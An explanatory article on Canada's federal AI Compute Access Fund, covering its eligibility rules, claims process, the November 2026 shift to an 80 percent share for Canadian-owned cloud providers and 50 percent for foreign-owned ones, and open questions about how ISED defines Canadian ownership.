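# Canada's 80 percent cost share for AI computing bought from Canadian-owned providers

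## What is the AI Compute Access Fund?

The AI Compute Access Fund is a Canadian federal program that repays smaller companies part of the cost of renting computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, runs it. The fund began with up to $300 million and now has $1 billion (amounts are in Canadian dollars). On 26 November 2026, Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, announced new rates, which the technology news site BetaKit reported in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access* (2026). A company can recover up to 80 percent of its eligible costs if it rents from a "sovereign", Canadian-owned provider, or up to 50 percent if it rents from another eligible provider.

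### Compute, clouds and hyperscalers

"Compute" means the processing power that AI systems use, and also the chips and data centres that supply it. A model needs compute at two stages. During training, chips process large amounts of data repeatedly and adjust the model's internal numbers a little each time, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks if the model is large. The second stage, called inference, begins once the model is in service. Each question or image that a customer sends requires a new calculation, so the cost of inference grows with the number of customers. Many smaller companies avoid most of the cost of training by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on their own data.

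Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. A server full of current GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, uses a lot of electricity and cooling, and loses value as faster chips arrive. A young company that needs such servers heavily for six weeks and lightly afterwards has little reason to buy them. It rents them, usually by the hour, from a cloud provider, a business that owns data centres and sells access to them over the internet.

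The largest cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. All three belong to US companies and operate data centres in Canada. They sell storage, databases and software tools as well as processing power, so a company that has built its product on one of them may find it costly to leave, even when a smaller competitor charges less for processing power.

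Small customers also compete with very large ones for the same machines. Nichols (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, described smaller AI startups as getting crowded out of the race for compute. The fund helps cover what they pay for compute, but it does not build data centres or reserve chips.

### How the fund came about

Accounts of when the fund began differ because the government introduced it in stages. On 5 December 2024 François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, a $2 billion package from the 2024 federal budget. The Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024) set aside up to $300 million of it for the fund and promised an official launch in spring 2025. ISED's program pages date the fund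 from this announcement, while some press reports date it from the official launch, which Champagne held on 7 March 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025). A web portal opened at that point, as BetaKit's *Canadian government opens $300-million AI Compute Access Fund in latest AI commitment* (2025) reported, but companies could not yet submit full applications. Those opened on 25 June (Government of Canada, 2025), after Solomon had taken over the file, and the first call closed on 31 July.

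The rest of the strategy funded computing supply. Up to $700 million was for new or larger commercial data centres in Canada, and up to $1 billion was for public supercomputing, including a Canadian-owned machine for researchers and some industry users. Because data centres take years to build, the government presented the fund as the near-term measure, which would help companies pay for computing while private investors built domestic capacity.

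The fund's extra $700 million comes from the new national AI strategy that the government published in June 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*. The strategy is called AI for All, according to Faisal (2026) in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*. This money is separate from the $700 million allocated to commercial data centres in 2024.

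The fund began as a way to help companies buy compute and has become, in part, a way to find customers for Canadian-owned providers. ISED's *Program Guide* (2025), the rulebook for the first phase, set out three objectives. Two were about helping Canadian companies bring AI products to market, and the third was to support the use of "a diverse range of external compute suppliers". The first phase covered two-thirds of the cost of compute located in Canada and half the cost of compute elsewhere, but none of the objectives was to have companies buy from Canadian owners. By May 2026, Solomon was describing a "dual policy goal", as quoted in BetaKit's *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund* (2026). The first goal was access to compute, and the second was "to make sure they're using Canadian". In November he said that the fund would also help create the demand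 that supports investment in Canadian-owned infrastructure.

### Who can apply

Under the first-phase guide, applicants must be for-profit companies that are registered in Canada, have fewer than 500 full-time-equivalent employees and develop AI products or services. They must have a research and development team in Canada and carry out the project there. They must also earn revenue or have raised at least a Series A round, which is typically a startup's first large investment from venture capital funds. Universities and non-profit bodies cannot apply on their own, but several organisations may form a consortium led by one eligible company. ISED exempts Indigenous businesses from the incorporation rule if they are at least 51 percent Indigenous-owned and controlled and show a clear benefit to Indigenous communities.

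Under these criteria, registration, staff and activity in Canada are enough, and the applicant does not have to be Canadian-owned. The November rule adds an ownership test for the company that sells the compute. The conditions for buyers in BetaKit's report on that announcement are much the same as before.

The applicant also needs a compute supplier. Under the first-phase guide, the supply contract may still be in progress when the company applies, but it must be in place before the company signs with the government. BetaKit has described this condition more strictly, as an existing compute agreement. A company cannot claim for compute that it or one of its subsidiaries provides.

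Projects must have eligible costs of between $100,000 and $5 million. That range applies to the company's bill, of which the fund pays a share, though some press accounts present it as the size of the payment. A company with a larger bill can apply with only the part that fits. Training, fine-tuning and inference are all eligible. ISED accepts provider charges for processing, storage, monitoring, security and software licences tied to the compute. It excludes sales taxes, support plans, legal fees and data transfer fees, which can be noticeable for a company that moves large files in and out of a cloud.

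### From application to repayment

A company first sends ISED a statement of interest, a short form with basic facts about the business, the project and its likely yearly compute costs. ISED aims to answer within five business days, and only companies that pass this check may submit a full application. For the full application, ISED's *Application Guide* requires two years of financial statements, a detailed budget, a commercialization plan, a list of directors with their residency and affiliations, and the compute contract if one exists.

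Companies that meet the criteria are not guaranteed funding. Officials compare proposals on market potential, technical readiness, the company's finances and management, and the expected benefits to Canada. They also consider the mix of winners. ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund*, the program's web page, lists regional representation, ownership diversity, business size and risk among the considerations. A sound proposal can therefore lose to a similar one from another province. The department does not give unsuccessful applicants detailed feedback.

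A successful applicant receives a contribution agreement that sets the amount, the yearly allocations and the reporting duties. The company has 30 business days to accept and cannot renegotiate the terms. The contribution may be money the company keeps, money it must repay, or money it must repay unless it meets agreed milestones, such as bringing the product to market or registering significant intellectual property in Canada. ISED chooses the type during the assessment and reserves non-repayable contributions for projects with strong benefits to Canada and an acceptable level of risk.

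A company pays its cloud provider in full, submits a claim with supporting documents, and receives the fund's share once an officer has verified the claim. Under the first-phase rates, a company that spent $900,000 with a provider in Canada could later recover up to $600,000. Companies normally submit claims once a quarter, and ISED aims to review each within 30 business days. Even if ISED meets that target, a company could wait four months or more to be reimbursed for an invoice it paid at the start of a quarter. Until then, it needs enough cash or credit to cover the whole bill.

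Costs are generally eligible only if the company incurs them after both sides have signed the agreement. ISED can make case-by-case exceptions for costs incurred between its approval of a proposal and the signing, but a company that buys compute while waiting for a decision does so at its own risk.

### The first 89 companies

ISED had aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days of the call's closing in July 2025, which meant late 2025. But a federal register of briefing notes lists ISED's *Update on AI Compute Access Fund Project Selection* (2026), a note to the minister "for decision" dated 23 April 2026, so some selection decisions were still open nearly nine months after the call closed. On 12 May, the Government of Canada (2026) announced the first awards, $66 million for 44 projects. Solomon announced more than $52 million for a further 45 companies on 26 November, bringing the first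 phase to over $118 million for 89 companies, an average of about $1.3 million each.

Most recipients apply AI to a particular industry. SenseNet detects wildfires, and Spare plans public transit routes. The November group includes Solink, an Ottawa video surveillance company; myStoria, a virtual health care platform from Kitchener, Ontario; and Ultimarii, a Calgary company that applies AI to regulatory work. Public descriptions cover what these companies sell but give few details about what they run on the rented chips. A wildfire detector would ordinarily need compute to train a model to recognise the signs of a fire, and then to check incoming data for as long as the service operates. The fund's rules cover both uses.

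ProposalForge's *AI Compute Access Fund*, a listing from a site that tracks public funding, puts the May awards at $66.2 million across nine provinces, in line with the official total. Spare's award is among the largest at $3.4 million, almost exactly the most a company could get (67 percent of the $5 million cost ceiling, or $3.35 million). A company that used only compute outside Canada could have received no more than $2.5 million. If the listing is right, its eleven largest awards, all of $2.9 million or more, must therefore go at least partly towards compute that the first-phase rules classed as Canadian. That class then included foreign companies' data centres in Canada.

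It is harder to tell how far demand exceeded the money available. Solomon called the fund "oversubscribed" in May, and the government reported "numerous applications" without giving a figure. Yet by late November 2026, sixteen months after the call had closed, the announced awards came to only about 39 percent of the original $300 million. Companies may have asked for far more than the fund held while officials worked slowly through the applications, and the government did say in May that more offers would follow. The slow pace leaves the companies that waited with less time to claim. Under the first-phase guide, projects could last up to three years but must all end by 31 March 2028. Unless ISED has moved that date, a company that signed its agreement in late November has about sixteen months in which to claim.

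The second phase has opened with a narrower call, for health and life sciences projects only. Full applications are due on 4 January 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*. Companies therefore have a little under six weeks from the announcement to apply, about as long as applicants had in the summer of 2025.

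## What changed in November 2026?

Until November 2026, the fund's rate depended on where the chips were. A company that rented GPUs in a Montréal data centre could recover up to two-thirds of the cost, whether a Canadian business or Amazon owned the data centre. For new applicants, the rate now also depends on who owns the provider. It is up to 80 percent for a sovereign provider, which must be Canadian-owned, and up to 50 percent for a foreign-owned subsidiary, which is a company registered in Canada with a foreign parent.

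The cost share rose from 67 to 80 percent for customers of Canadian-owned clouds and fell from 67 to 50 percent for customers of the hyperscalers' Canadian data centres. McIntyre reported in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (2026) that the hyperscalers' customers had previously qualified for the same 67 percent. BetaKit presented the new top rate as an increase, which is right only for customers of Canadian-owned clouds.

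The first-phase terms in the table come from ISED's guide of June 2025, and the second-phase terms from reports by McIntyre, BetaKit and Faisal.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned provider, machines in Canada | Up to two-thirds | Up to 80 percent |
| Foreign-owned subsidiary, machines in Canada | Up to two-thirds | Up to 50 percent |
| Machines outside Canada | Up to half, ending 31 March 2027 | Probably nothing, but reports differ |
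| Eligible costs per project | $100,000 to $5 million | $100,000 to $5 million |
| Largest possible contribution | About $3.35 million | $4 million with a sovereign provider, $2.5 million with a foreign-owned subsidiary |
| Sectors | Any | Health and life sciences in the first call |
| End date | 31 March 2028 | 31 March 2030, reportedly |

### From location to ownership

Section 1.4.5 of ISED's 2025 guide defined a Canadian provider as one that was incorporated in Canada and kept all the computing, storage and processing behind its AI services in Canadian data centres. Under a note to the section, ISED would treat a multinational as domestic if it had a registered Canadian entity and confirmed that the infrastructure and data stayed in the country, so the parent company's nationality did not affect the rate.

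The guide ruled out any provider with its headquarters or operations in a country that was under Canadian sanctions or raised national security concerns. This excluded a few suppliers but did not affect US companies.

Keeping the machines in Canada used to be enough for the top rate, but in the second phase the provider must also be Canadian-owned. According to the summary of the updated guide in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) by Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, a sovereign provider must be Canadian-owned, run its infrastructure in Canada, and process and store data there. Customers of a Canadian-owned cloud that serves them from a data centre in Virginia would therefore not get the 80 percent rate.

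The two phases may also differ in how ISED treats a company with several suppliers. In the first phase, ISED applied a separate rate to each cost. A company that spent $600,000 on compute in Canada and $300,000 on compute in the United States could recover $400,000 of its Canadian spending and $150,000 of its US spending. Reports on the second phase give a rate for each kind of provider but do not explain what happens when one project uses both.

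Whether ISED still applies the rate cost by cost matters to the many AI companies that keep their databases and customer accounts with a hyperscaler but could rent GPUs for training elsewhere. If it does, such a company can move only its training to a Canadian-owned cloud and claim 80 percent on that part. If a single rate covers the whole project, the company must either move everything or accept 50 percent. Applying the rate cost by cost would be closer to the old practice and would make the higher rate much easier to use.

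ISED made the change by revising a program guide, which it can do without new legislation. In the 2025 edition, the department said it would update the guide from time to time, so the rates could change again before the next call. A company about to sign a long contract with a cloud provider is safer relying on its signed agreement with ISED than on the published rates.

### Compute outside Canada

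Computing bought from a US hyperscaler may run in Canada or abroad. An Amazon Web Services customer, for example, can choose to run a machine in Montréal or northern Virginia. The fund's share has fallen from two-thirds to half for machines in Montréal. It used to be half for machines in Virginia, and the reports disagree about what it is now.

BetaKit describes the 50 percent rate as covering "cloud-based AI compute services", with no condition on location. Read literally, that would include data centres in the United States. Faisal limits the rate to "other eligible Canadian-based providers". McIntyre applies it to compute from a Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company but does not specify where the servers are. Such a subsidiary could sell time on its parent's servers abroad.

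The narrower reading is more likely. The 2025 guide already limited ISED funding from 1 April 2027 to compute that the department classed as Canadian. A second phase that paid for American data centres until 2030 would reverse that decision just after the program had become more favourable to Canadian suppliers.

Even if ISED carried the old rule over unchanged, new applicants would get almost nothing from it. Proposals in the current call are due on 4 January 2027. If ISED decides within 60 to 90 business days, its target in the first phase, successful companies will hear between the end of March and the middle of May. They can normally claim only costs incurred after they sign an agreement, and by then the period for foreign compute would be over or within days of ending. A company that plans to train its model in a US data centre should assume that the fund will pay none of the cost unless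 ISED confirms otherwise.

### What "up to" means

The percentage applies to eligible costs, which are usually smaller than the cloud bill. If a company owes a Canadian-owned provider $1 million before tax, including $60,000 for moving data and $40,000 for a support plan, it could claim on $900,000 under the first-phase exclusions. At 80 percent, it would recover $720,000, or 72 percent of the bill. The $5 million ceiling has a stronger effect on large users. A company with $8 million in otherwise eligible costs could recover at most $4 million, or half.

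ISED's 2025 guide also excluded interest, late fees, fines, and prepayments for services that run past the end of the contribution agreement. The exclusion of prepayments can be expensive, because cloud providers commonly give discounts to customers who commit to a machine for one or three years. A company that prepays for three years with two years left on its agreement would have to cover the third year itself.

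The exclusion of data transfer fees fits poorly with the aims of the second phase. Cloud providers often charge customers for taking data out, and a company that leaves a hyperscaler for a Canadian-owned cloud may have to move large training sets and years of customer records. If the exclusion still stands, the company will have to pay those fees itself unless the old provider waives them, even though the fund will cover most of the new provider's bill.

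Whether a company must repay the money can matter more than the headline rate. ISED's web page for the first phase describes repayable funding as the option for a strong proposal without significant public benefits. The fund would lend such a company most of the money for its compute, which would help with cash flow, but the company would eventually pay the whole bill. A company could be better off with a 50 percent contribution that it keeps than with an 80 percent contribution that it must repay.

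The conditional form falls in between. Under the 2025 guide, ISED could waive repayment if the product earned no revenue, or if it never reached the market but the company maintained the project's public benefits. A startup may therefore not know for several years how much of its subsidy it will keep. BetaKit and Stan report the awards so far only as totals, without separating the money companies keep from the money they owe.

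The first-phase guide capped combined aid from federal, provincial, territorial and municipal governments at 100 percent of eligible costs. Applicants had to disclose every source, including rebates and forgivable loans. If that limit still applies, a company with an 80 percent contribution could seek the other 20 percent from a province and pay nothing for its eligible compute. Under the first-phase rate, other public aid could cover up to 33 percent.

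Applicants in the first phase also had to state how much they wanted in each federal fiscal year (April to March), and a cost was eligible only in the year for which ISED had provided the money. If a company's training run slips from February to May, its allocation could be in the wrong year.

BetaKit's report confirms that the cost range and the main conditions for applicants still apply in the second phase. The reports on the new guide do not mention the excluded costs, the repayment rules, the cap on combined aid or the yearly allocations. ISED had no obvious reason to drop these provisions, since none of them concerns who owns the provider, but applicants would need to check each one in the current guide.

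### The 89 existing recipients

Companies that already have awards very probably keep the old rates. According to Stan, all 89 belong to the first phase, including the 45 whose awards Solomon announced on the same day as the new rule. Each company's contribution agreement fixes its terms, and no report on the November announcement mentions changes to existing agreements.

The old terms are better for some of these companies. A first-phase recipient that rents from a hyperscaler's Canadian data centre can claim 67 percent until 31 March 2028, while a new recipient that rents the same machine can claim at most 50 percent. First-phase recipients that buy from Canadian-owned clouds may be worse off than their new competitors, who may get 80 percent. For about a year, two companies could receive different shares for the same kind of work with the same provider because they applied in different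 calls.

First-phase recipients that use compute abroad have an earlier deadline, because their 50 percent share ends on 31 March 2027 under the 2025 guide. A company that learned of its award in late November 2026 has about four months to claim for foreign compute. After that, it can still use its hyperscaler, but it must move the work to a Canadian region to keep claiming.

An existing recipient might want to apply again for the higher rate. The 2025 guide allowed one application per business number but did not make clear whether that limit applied to a single call or to the life of the fund. Either way, the cap on combined aid would prevent a company from claiming both 67 percent and 80 percent of the same invoice.

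It is also unclear which rates will apply to the roughly $182 million that the first phase has not awarded. Faisal counts this money among the more than $880 million still available for the health call and later ones. But more offers from the first call may follow, and any company that receives one will have applied under the old guide. If ISED honours that guide's terms, part of the $1 billion will be paid out at the 67 percent rate, which does not favour Canadian-owned providers.

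### The health and life sciences call

So far, companies can apply for the 80 percent rate only for AI projects in health and the life sciences, the subject of the second phase's first call. Faisal describes these projects as work to support research, patient outcomes and the performance of the health system. Calls for other sectors are to follow. A company that makes software for farms or banks cannot yet claim the new rates, even if it already uses a Canadian-owned cloud.

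According to Faisal, companies must first send a statement of interest by 17 December 2026, three weeks after the announcement. Faisal and Telecompaper give the same January deadline for full proposals. ISED allows itself five business days to reply, so a company that sends its form on the last day may not hear until 24 December. It would then have eleven days, over Christmas and New Year, to finish the full proposal.

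This timetable favours companies that already have a supplier. If applicants may still submit a quote while they negotiate, as in the first phase, a hospital software company that now runs on Microsoft Azure could get a quote from a Canadian-owned provider and apply at the 80 percent rate. If ISED requires an existing agreement, as BetaKit's report implies, the same company has until early January to choose a new provider, test its software there and sign a contract. Many such companies would keep their current provider and apply for 50 percent.

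The second phase reportedly runs until 31 March 2030, two years longer than the first, which gives companies more time to use their awards and ISED more time to make them. ISED announced about $118 million in awards in the twenty months after the fund's official launch in March 2025, or roughly $6 million a month. To award the remaining $882 million by the end date, it would have to average about $22 million a month. In practice it would have to go faster, because companies can claim only after they have bought the compute, and awards made in the last months would leave them little time to do so.

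Nobody has yet received a payment at the 80 percent rate. The first call took more than nine months from its closing date to the first awards. If the health call takes as long, its winners will hear around October 2027.

### The government's reasons

When the fund opened for applications in June 2025, the Government of Canada justified it by citing businesses' near-term needs. Those needs are not a reason to favor Canadian-owned providers, since a startup that is short of GPUs can use Amazon's as well as a Canadian company's.

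Solomon's case in November 2026 focused more on the sellers. "Canadian ideas need Canadian computing power," he said in a statement that Stan quotes. He argued that the fund creates demand for Canadian-owned infrastructure, an argument familiar from other industries. A data centre costs a great deal before it earns anything, and lenders want to see customers before they finance one. Hyperscalers can show them thousands of existing clients, but smaller Canadian cloud providers often cannot, so a subsidy that brings them customers may help them borrow and build.

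To justify a 30-point difference, the government needs a reason beyond demand to prefer Canadian owners, because Microsoft also invests in Canada when Canadian demand grows, and its data centres there use Canadian land, power and labour. Leela Polushin, whom ISED's *Government of Canada to make announcement on AI compute* (2026) lists as Solomon's press secretary, gave McIntyre such a reason, saying that Canada must keep control over capabilities and decisions critical to its national interests. She added that the definition of sovereign compute applies only to this subsidy, although the principle behind it is general. The AI for All strategy had already called in June for sovereign infrastructure under Canadian control and Canadian law, and the new rules turn that phrase into conditions that a provider can pass or fail.

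The new rates put the fund's two goals, access to compute and support for Canadian-owned clouds, in conflict. Each public dollar supports $1.25 of computing at the 80 percent rate and $2 at the 50 percent rate. The remaining $882 million would help pay for about $1.1 billion of compute if it all went to customers of Canadian-owned providers, and almost $1.8 billion if it all went to customers of foreign-owned subsidiaries. The more companies switch to get the higher rate, the less computing the fund can support, unless Canadian-owned clouds are cheaper than the hyperscalers by enough to make up the difference.

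## Which cloud providers count as sovereign?

To qualify for the 80 percent rate, a company must buy from a provider that meets all of ISED's ownership and location tests. Under the updated program guide, as Geist summarises it, the provider must be a Canadian corporation with "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority". It must also operate its machines in Canada and store and process data there. These tests clearly exclude the hyperscalers and probably admit the large telecommunications companies Bell and TELUS. Smaller private clouds are harder to judge because outsiders usually cannot see who owns them.

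### The tests

Incorporation is the easiest test to pass. A foreign company can set up a Canadian corporation in a few days, and the hyperscalers did this long ago. The test excludes only suppliers that sell into Canada without a company there.

The ownership test is the one that changes the outcome for most large providers. The word "ultimate" means ISED will look past the immediate shareholder to the owner at the top of the chain. If a New York company owns an Ontario holding company that owns a cloud provider, the provider's ultimate owner is in New York.

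According to McIntyre's summary of the rules, a provider's governance and decision-making authority must both be in Canada. A provider whose shareholders all live in Calgary could therefore fail to qualify if its executives run it from Texas.

The tests for infrastructure and data are largely the same as in the first phase. They now matter mainly for Canadian-owned companies that also have machines abroad.

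### What the guide leaves undefined

Neither Geist nor McIntyre reports what percentage of a provider Canadians must own. A simple majority is the most natural reading, but that could mean a majority of the votes or of the company's value. Companies often issue both voting and non-voting shares, so Canadians can hold most of a company's votes but a minority of its value, or the reverse.

Chains of companies make the problem worse. Suppose Canadians own 51 percent of a holding company, the holding company owns 51 percent of a cloud provider, and foreigners own the rest of both. The Canadians control the provider because they can outvote the foreigners at each level, but their share of its value is only 51 percent of 51 percent, or about 26 percent. Whether the provider counts as Canadian therefore depends on whether ISED looks at control or value.

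Canada's airline rules are more exact. *Canadian Dupes* (2026), a policy paper from the Canadian Shield Institute on what makes a company Canadian, summarises them. Canadians must own and control at least 51 percent of an airline's voting interests, no single foreigner may hold more than 25 percent, and Canadians must control the airline "in fact". The last condition covers influence beyond voting interests, such as a lender's power to block major decisions. ISED could apply all three conditions to cloud providers, but there is no sign yet that it has.

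Geist writes that the standards for decision-making authority "remain undefined". ISED might look at where the directors and executives work, whether they are Canadian, or what they can do without a foreign investor's consent. For example, a Toronto cloud provider might have a Canadian chief executive and a US investor that holds 30 percent of the shares. Investors of that size often negotiate a veto over the annual budget, new debt or a sale of the company. With such a veto, the investor could stop the company from building a new data centre, even though the chief executive makes the daily decisions.

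The meaning of "operate" is also uncertain. Geist's summary concerns where the infrastructure operates, while McIntyre describes providers as "Canadian-owned and operated", which could also cover the people who run the infrastructure. Many cloud providers use support engineers in other time zones to cover the night shift. If an engineer in India can restart a server in Montréal, part of the server's operation arguably takes place outside Canada.

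The data test also leaves open which data must stay in Canada. A provider might keep a customer's training data there but send error logs, billing records or backup copies to a service in the United States. A strict reading would cover all of these, while a narrower one would cover only the data the customer uploads. A health company applying in the current call would want the strict version in its contract either way, because error logs can contain fragments of patient records.

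Finally, it is unclear whether a provider must keep its whole business in Canada or only the service that the subsidised customer buys. The main text of ISED's 2025 guide seemed to rule out any provider with a data centre abroad, but under the guide's note on multinationals, only the infrastructure and data in use mattered. If ISED keeps the note's approach, a Canadian-owned cloud with a second site in Texas can still qualify for work it does in Alberta.

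### Proof of ownership

In the first phase, section 1.5.6 of the 2025 guide required recipients that used domestic providers to submit documents showing that the provider qualified. This was manageable when the documents concerned incorporation and the location of data centres, since a corporate record and a letter from the provider would cover most of what was required.

Ownership is harder for a customer to prove. The best evidence is the provider's share register and any agreements that give investors special rights, but few private companies show either to a customer that spends a few hundred thousand dollars a year. A public register helps a little, because federally incorporated private companies must report the individuals who hold at least 25 percent of their shares or otherwise control them, and anyone can look up some of that information. But smaller holdings do not appear, and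 provincially incorporated companies follow their own province's rules.

It is not publicly clear which documents ISED will accept in the second phase. It might accept a signed declaration from the provider, which would be quick, but the customer could have to pay a larger share of the costs if the declaration were wrong. On $1 million of eligible costs, the customer's share is $200,000 with a sovereign provider and $500,000 with a foreign-owned subsidiary. A small company that budgeted for the lower figure could have trouble finding the other $300,000.

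A list of approved providers would remove most of this risk, and ISED would have to examine each provider only once. ISED did not use one in the first phase, and it is unclear whether it will publish one now. Until it does, an applicant considering a long contract can first ask the provider for a written statement of ownership and ask ISED whether it accepts that provider.

### Named providers

ISED has not publicly classified any of the companies in the table. The results are inferences from the reported tests and from what is generally known about each company's owners, made without a search of current share registers. A sale or a large new investment could change them.

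| Provider | Likely status | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, Canadian arm | Foreign-owned subsidiary | Clear | US parent |
| Microsoft, Canadian arm | Foreign-owned subsidiary | Clear | US parent |
| Google Cloud, Canadian arm | Foreign-owned subsidiary | Clear | US parent |
| OVHcloud, Canadian arm | Foreign-owned subsidiary | Clear | French parent |
| Bell | Sovereign | Probable | Canadian parent, under legal limits on foreign votes |
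| TELUS | Sovereign | Probable | Canadian parent, under legal limits on foreign votes |
| ThinkOn | Sovereign | Probable | Private company run from the Toronto area |
| Hypertec | Possibly sovereign | Uncertain | Montréal group; owners of the cloud business need checking |
| Denvr Dataworks | Possibly sovereign | Uncertain | Calgary company; investors' shares and rights need checking |

The hyperscalers' Canadian subsidiaries can meet the tests for incorporation, infrastructure and data, but they fail the test for ultimate ownership, whatever changes they make to their Canadian operations. Even if Microsoft hired only Canadian managers and kept all data in Québec and Ontario, its customers would still get at most 50 percent of their computing costs covered.

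The rule applies to other foreign companies as well as US ones. OVHcloud, for example, is a French provider with a large data centre in Beauharnois, near Montréal, and it often presents itself in Europe as an alternative to American cloud providers. A Canadian customer that chose it to avoid dependence on a US company would receive the same rate as an Amazon customer.

Bell and TELUS have the strongest claims among the large providers. Both have Canadian headquarters and sell AI computing from data centres in Canada. Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026) described the participants in a June 2026 infrastructure deal, including Bell and the AI developer Cohere, as "four Canadian companies". That description does not bind ISED, but telecommunications law supports the same conclusion, as explained below under listed companies. Both providers also have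 businesses in the United States, which matter for foreign court orders for data, but none of the reported tests counts them against a provider.

ThinkOn, Hypertec and Denvr Dataworks are all private. ThinkOn has long sold cloud services to Canadian governments as a Canadian-owned supplier, and governments have reason to check that claim. Hypertec builds servers and sells cloud services. The subsidy depends on who owns the company that signs the customer's contract, which may not be the company whose name is on the hardware. Denvr is a younger, Calgary-based business in a field where companies raise large sums to buy GPUs, so its investors' holdings and rights matter more than its location.

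ThinkOn and Denvr have also offered services from data centres outside Canada. Their customers would need to choose a Canadian location and, preferably, a contract that bars moving the work abroad.

### Listed companies

If "ultimate Canadian ownership" required Canadians to own every share, no listed company could qualify, because anyone can buy shares in one. ISED probably did not intend that, since it would exclude Bell and TELUS, two of the few Canadian-owned companies large enough to build AI data centres on their own.

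The law already limits foreign voting power in those two companies. Canadians must hold at least 80 percent of the voting shares in a large telecommunications carrier and at least two-thirds of those in its parent. Foreign investors may therefore own much of either group, but they cannot outvote the Canadians. Both companies should qualify if ISED requires Canadians to hold a majority of the votes.

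A listed cloud provider that is not a telecommunications carrier has no such protection. One could have its headquarters in Vancouver, where its directors and executives also live, while American index funds, European pension funds and thousands of individual investors abroad hold 65 percent of its shares. If none of them held more than 4 percent, the company would be mostly foreign-owned, but no foreigner would control it.

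Under the Investment Canada Act, the federal law on foreign takeovers, a corporation with mostly foreign shareholders can still count as Canadian-controlled if it shows that no one controls it through its voting shares and that at least two-thirds of its directors are Canadian. The Vancouver company would probably pass this test. It might not qualify under the fund's wording, because ISED refers to "ownership" as well as decision-making authority.

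If the company did not qualify for the 80 percent rate, it would not clearly qualify for the 50 percent rate either. McIntyre describes the lower rate as applying to Canadian subsidiaries of foreign companies, and the Vancouver company has no foreign parent. ISED would probably still pay the company's customers 50 percent, since it would be odd to give them less than Amazon's customers get, but the published summaries do not confirm this.

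### Foreign investment funds

A cloud provider would very probably lose its sovereign status if a foreign fund bought a majority stake, because the fund could replace the board. This would apply even if, for example, a US private equity fund bought 60 percent of a Toronto provider but kept its Canadian managers and left its data centres where they are.

Minority foreign stakes, which are very common among young technology companies, are harder to classify. A foreign investor with a 30 percent stake and a veto over budgets would exceed the airline rule's 25 percent limit for a single foreigner but would not disqualify a provider under a bare majority test. Some investors also hold notes or preferred shares that convert into ordinary shares, so a provider could be majority-Canadian when its customer applies for funding and majority-foreign a year later without anyone selling shares.

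Funds also have owners, and most keep the people who manage the money separate from the people who supply it. A manager in New York may invest mainly for Canadian pension plans, while a manager in Toronto may raise most of its money in Asia. The New York fund looks Canadian if ISED traces ownership to the source of the money, but the Toronto fund does if ISED traces control. Tracing control fits better with the guide's emphasis on decision-making authority, and officials would find it easier because funds rarely publish lists of their investors.

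A provider may also be sold while a customer is still claiming. Suppose a startup spends $1 million a year with a sovereign provider, and a US company buys the provider after the first year. If ISED then applied the lower rate, the fund's contribution would drop from $800,000 to $500,000 a year for the same machines. ISED could fix the rate for the life of the agreement, but it would then be paying the sovereign rate for compute from a foreign-owned company. A careful customer would ask for the right to leave, or a lower price, if the provider loses its sovereign status.

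### Companies that resell a US cloud

Many Canadian technology firms buy computing from a hyperscaler, add advice or software, and send the customer a single bill. Such a reseller may be a Canadian corporation with Canadian owners and managers. If it uses Amazon's data centre in Montréal, the machines and the data are also in Canada.

Paying the 80 percent rate when a Canadian-owned company resells a foreign provider's compute would defeat the rate's purpose. A startup that buys $1 million of eligible compute directly from Amazon's Canadian arm could recover at most $500,000. Through a reseller that added 10 percent, the same compute would cost $1.1 million, of which the fund would pay $880,000 and the startup $220,000. The startup would save $280,000, the reseller would earn $100,000, and Amazon would still receive $1 million. The public would pay $380,000 more for the same work on the same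 foreign-owned machines.

If a Canadian-owned company resells Amazon's cloud, the infrastructure test probably prevents its customers from getting the 80 percent share. The provider must operate its compute infrastructure in Canada, and a reseller doesn't operate Amazon's infrastructure. ISED would have good reason to base the share on who runs the machines rather than who sends the invoice, and the reseller's customer would then get 50 percent.

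Some arrangements fall in between. A Canadian-owned cloud may use its own GPUs most of the time and rent extra ones from a hyperscaler when demand is high. Its customer might not know which machines handled a job, and the monthly bill may not show it. To claim 80 percent safely, the customer would need records that separate work done on the provider's own machines from work done on rented ones, or a promise from the provider to use only its own.

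A Canadian company that runs Microsoft's cloud software on its own servers has a stronger case for counting as sovereign, because it operates the machines and decides who can use them, although it depends on Microsoft for updates. None of the reported tests is about where software or chips come from. A rule against foreign technology would disqualify almost every provider, since, as Geist points out, reliance on foreign chips, software and AI models is largely unavoidable.

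### Canadian clouds in foreign-owned buildings

Cloud companies often rent space in someone else's data centre. The landlord supplies the building, electricity, cooling and physical security, and the tenant brings its own servers. Foreign companies own many of these buildings. Equinix, a US data centre company, bought 13 Canadian sites from Bell in 2020.

A Canadian-owned cloud provider that runs its own servers in an Equinix building in Canada probably counts as sovereign. As reported, ISED's wording requires the provider to operate infrastructure, but not to own the land or building. Equinix, a foreign company, normally cannot read data on a tenant's machines, but it could cut the power or lock the doors in a rent dispute, so it would keep some practical influence over the service.

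Leased or mortgaged chips raise the same issue. A small provider may lease its GPUs from a foreign finance company or borrow against them from a foreign bank. The provider runs the GPUs either way, but the foreign company or bank could repossess them after a default. If ISED treated every such lease or loan as foreign ownership, it would rule out many of the young companies that the higher rate is meant to help.

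### The supercomputer program's definition

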